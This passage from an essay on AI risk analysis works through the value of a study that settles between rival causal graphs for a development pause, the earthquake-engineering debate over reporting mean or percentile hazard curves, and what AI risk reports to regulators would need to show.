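Suppose a perfect study could reveal the right graph before the developers choose. They would pause if it was graph A, for a risk of 4%, and build the emergency response if it was graph B, for a risk of 8%. With equal weights, the expected risk is 6% with the study and 8% without it, so the study lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. This is also the average of the emergency response's regrets, 4 and 0. With a weight of 0.8 on graph A, the study lowers the expected risk from 6.4% to 4.8%, or by 1.6 points.

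If w is the weight on graph A, the study is worth 4w points when w is below two thirds and 8(1 − w) points when it is above. It is worth most, about 2.7 points, when w is two thirds, which is where the best option changes. A developer who is 95% sure of graph A would gain only 0.4 points from the study.

Real studies make mistakes. If the graphs start with equal weights, a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth 0.8 points. A study that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing for this decision, because even a result favouring graph A would raise that graph's weight to just 60%, and the developers would still build the emergency response.

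A better estimate of the agreed 10% also wouldn't help them choose. The emergency response is already less risky than continuing, and would still be if a study revised the 10% to 9% or 12%. A study could matter only if it might lower the estimated risk of continuing below that of the best alternative, without also lowering the estimate for the alternative.

The scoring method from the adversarial collaboration would miss this because it measures how far the answer to a question would move someone's estimate of the risk. If the estimate is for the present course, the question of which graph is right scores zero, because the risk is 10% under either graph. But for developers who give the graphs equal weight, learning the answer would lower the expected risk by 2 percentage points. To find the cruxes that matter for policy, researchers would have to score questions by how much the answers could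 improve the choice.

The value of a study also depends on what other options are available. The earlier combination of an emergency response and a conditional pause had a risk of 5% under graph A and 9% under graph B. If that combination is available, developers who weight the graphs equally can get an average risk of 7% without the study, so the study would lower it by only 1 percentage point. They should also subtract from that benefit any risk that builds up while they wait for the results. Grossi argues that uncertainty about the options affects any estimate of the probability of doom. It also affects estimates of the value of research.

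### The mean or the percentiles?

Engineers who assess earthquake risk have argued for decades about how to report rival models. They need a hazard curve, which gives the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed any given level. They usually build a logic tree, in which each branch is one combination of assumptions about where earthquakes occur, how large they get and how shaking spreads. Experts weight the branches, and each branch produces its own curve. One project's tree for Hanhikivi, a nuclear site in Finland, had 6,885 branches.

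Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland*, review the dispute over whether to design for the weighted mean curve or a percentile curve, such as the median, which has half the weight below it, or the 84th percentile.

In 1993 McGuire argued for showing the mean together with several percentiles, and for using the mean if only one result is needed, because it reflects every scenario, including the extreme ones. Abrahamson and Bommer objected in 2005 that for very rare events, the mean can rise above the high percentiles. Suppose ten branches have equal weight. Nine put the yearly probability of severe shaking at one in a million, and the tenth puts it at one in a thousand. The mean is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the median, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth branch. Abrahamson and Bommer also regarded the weights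 as degrees of confidence in the models, not as probabilities, which would make a weighted mean hard to interpret.

McGuire and colleagues replied that if a branch is implausible, the analyst should remove it or give it a very low weight, rather than keep it and choose a percentile that ignores it. They also pointed out that the median depends on a somewhat arbitrary distinction between randomness and ignorance. For example, one modeller could treat severe shaking as a random event with a yearly probability of one in 10,000. Another could use two branches, giving a 10% weight to an undiscovered fault that raises the probability to one in 1,000, and a 90% weight to no fault and no risk. The mean is one in 10,000 in both models, but the median is one in 10,000 in the first and zero in the second.

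Regulators differ on which statistic to use. According to Mäntyniemi and colleagues, Belgium and Switzerland use the mean, and Finland uses the median. Germany reported the 84th percentile for its northern sites and the median for its southern ones. The choice matters more for rarer events. In a Finnish example, the mean curve is closer to the median at a yearly probability of one in 100,000, and closer to the 84th percentile at one in ten million.

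OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, the website for the 2023 US seismic hazard model, maps both the mean and the median hazard and warns that outlying branches can dominate the mean. It also maps the percentile at which the mean lies, so readers can see where a few branches are responsible for most of the estimated hazard.

The case for using the mean applies fairly well to AI. If a few graphs with a very high risk account for most of an average, that is a reason to examine those graphs, not to switch to a median that ignores them. But earthquake engineers have an easier problem in one respect. Their curves all support making a building stronger and differ only on how much stronger, whereas the graphs in the pause example support opposite actions.

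Percentiles can't show which graph each risk figure comes from. Suppose the developers could pause, with a risk of 4% under graph A and 16% under graph B, or speed up, with a risk of 16% under graph A and 4% under graph B. With equal weights, the two options have the same mean, range and percentiles, so their charts would be identical. A reader can tell them apart only if the chart labels each figure with its graph.

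### One curve or several

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, describes six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. Abrahamsson (2000), in *Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis*, summarises them. They apply to the pause example as follows, with a weight of 0.6 on graph A:

| Level | What the analyst reports | Best option |
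|---|---|---|
| 0. Identify the hazard | AI might cause a catastrophe | Unclear |
| 1. Worst case | A catastrophe is possible whatever the developers do | Unclear |
| 2. Plausible upper bound | Continue 10%, pause 16%, emergency response 8% | Emergency response |
| 3. Best estimate (here, the likelier graph) | Continue 10%, pause 4%, emergency response 8% | Pause |
| 4. One aggregate risk curve | Continue 10%, pause 8.8%, emergency response 8% | Emergency response |
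| 5. A family of risk curves | The figures under each graph, with the weights | Emergency response, but a pause if graph A is right |

At level 4, the analyst combines every source of uncertainty in one curve, so readers can't tell how much of the spread comes from chance and how much from disagreement about the underlying hypotheses. At level 5, the analyst draws separate curves for the rival hypotheses, so readers can see that a pause could be the best option or the worst.

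Level 5 takes more work, and Abrahamsson stresses that no single method suits every situation. Level 0 may be enough when a precaution is cheap and obviously worthwhile. Level 4 is enough for choosing between options if the same option comes out best on every curve. The analyst has to look at the separate curves to check this, but may not have to print them all.

A family of curves from one team can still be too narrow. Abrahamsson describes an exercise between 1988 and 1990 in which 11 teams from different European countries analysed the same ammonia storage facility and produced very different estimates of the risk. Anyone who read only one team's report would probably have underestimated the uncertainty, however carefully that team had described its own doubts. This supports Jackson and colleagues' advice to use several models of AI risk, provided that different people draw the graphs.

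### What an AI risk report would have to show

Touzet and colleagues outline a process in which AI developers model the risks of their systems, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with risk limits set in advance. They want developers to state their uncertainty explicitly. The pause example shows why this matters. Suppose the limit is 9%, and a regulator stops any developer whose estimated risk is higher. Both camps agree that continuing has a risk of 10%, so the regulator orders a pause, even though the camps disagree about what a pause would do. If graph B is right, pausing raises the risk to 16%.

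To prevent this, the report would need to give the risk for each available option, including the regulator's own options. This must be the risk if someone imposes the option, not the risk an observer would infer from seeing developers choose it.

The report would also need to show each option's risk under each graph, which arrow the graphs differ on, and whose view each graph represents. With dozens of graphs, a full table would be unreadable, so the analyst could group the graphs by which option does best under them, then report each group's total weight and each option's average effect within the group. The total weights alone wouldn't be enough because, like vote counts, they leave out the size of the effects.

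CCSP's draft advice leaves room for showing several figures for one option. The draft recommends that analysts mostly avoid putting ranges on probabilities, on the grounds that a probability already expresses uncertainty and there is no "true" probability for the range to contain. But it makes an exception for showing how a probability would change in response to specific new information. The draft advises against a range like "between 4% and 16%", but "4% if graph A is right and 16% if graph B is right" fits the exception. It gives the probability a person would hold after learning which graph is right, and researchers can look for evidence on that question.

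Numbers are less likely than words to hide disagreement. Morgan describes a test in which members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory board assigned probabilities to words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they assigned to "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000 between members. The two camps could easily both sign a statement that a pause is "likely to affect" the risk, despite their disagreement.

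The report should also include average effects, the weights used to calculate them, and the weight at which the best option changes. Readers who distrust the analyst's weights can then use their own. The report should include the value of a perfect study as well, because that is the most extra risk readers could accept while they wait to find out which graph is right.
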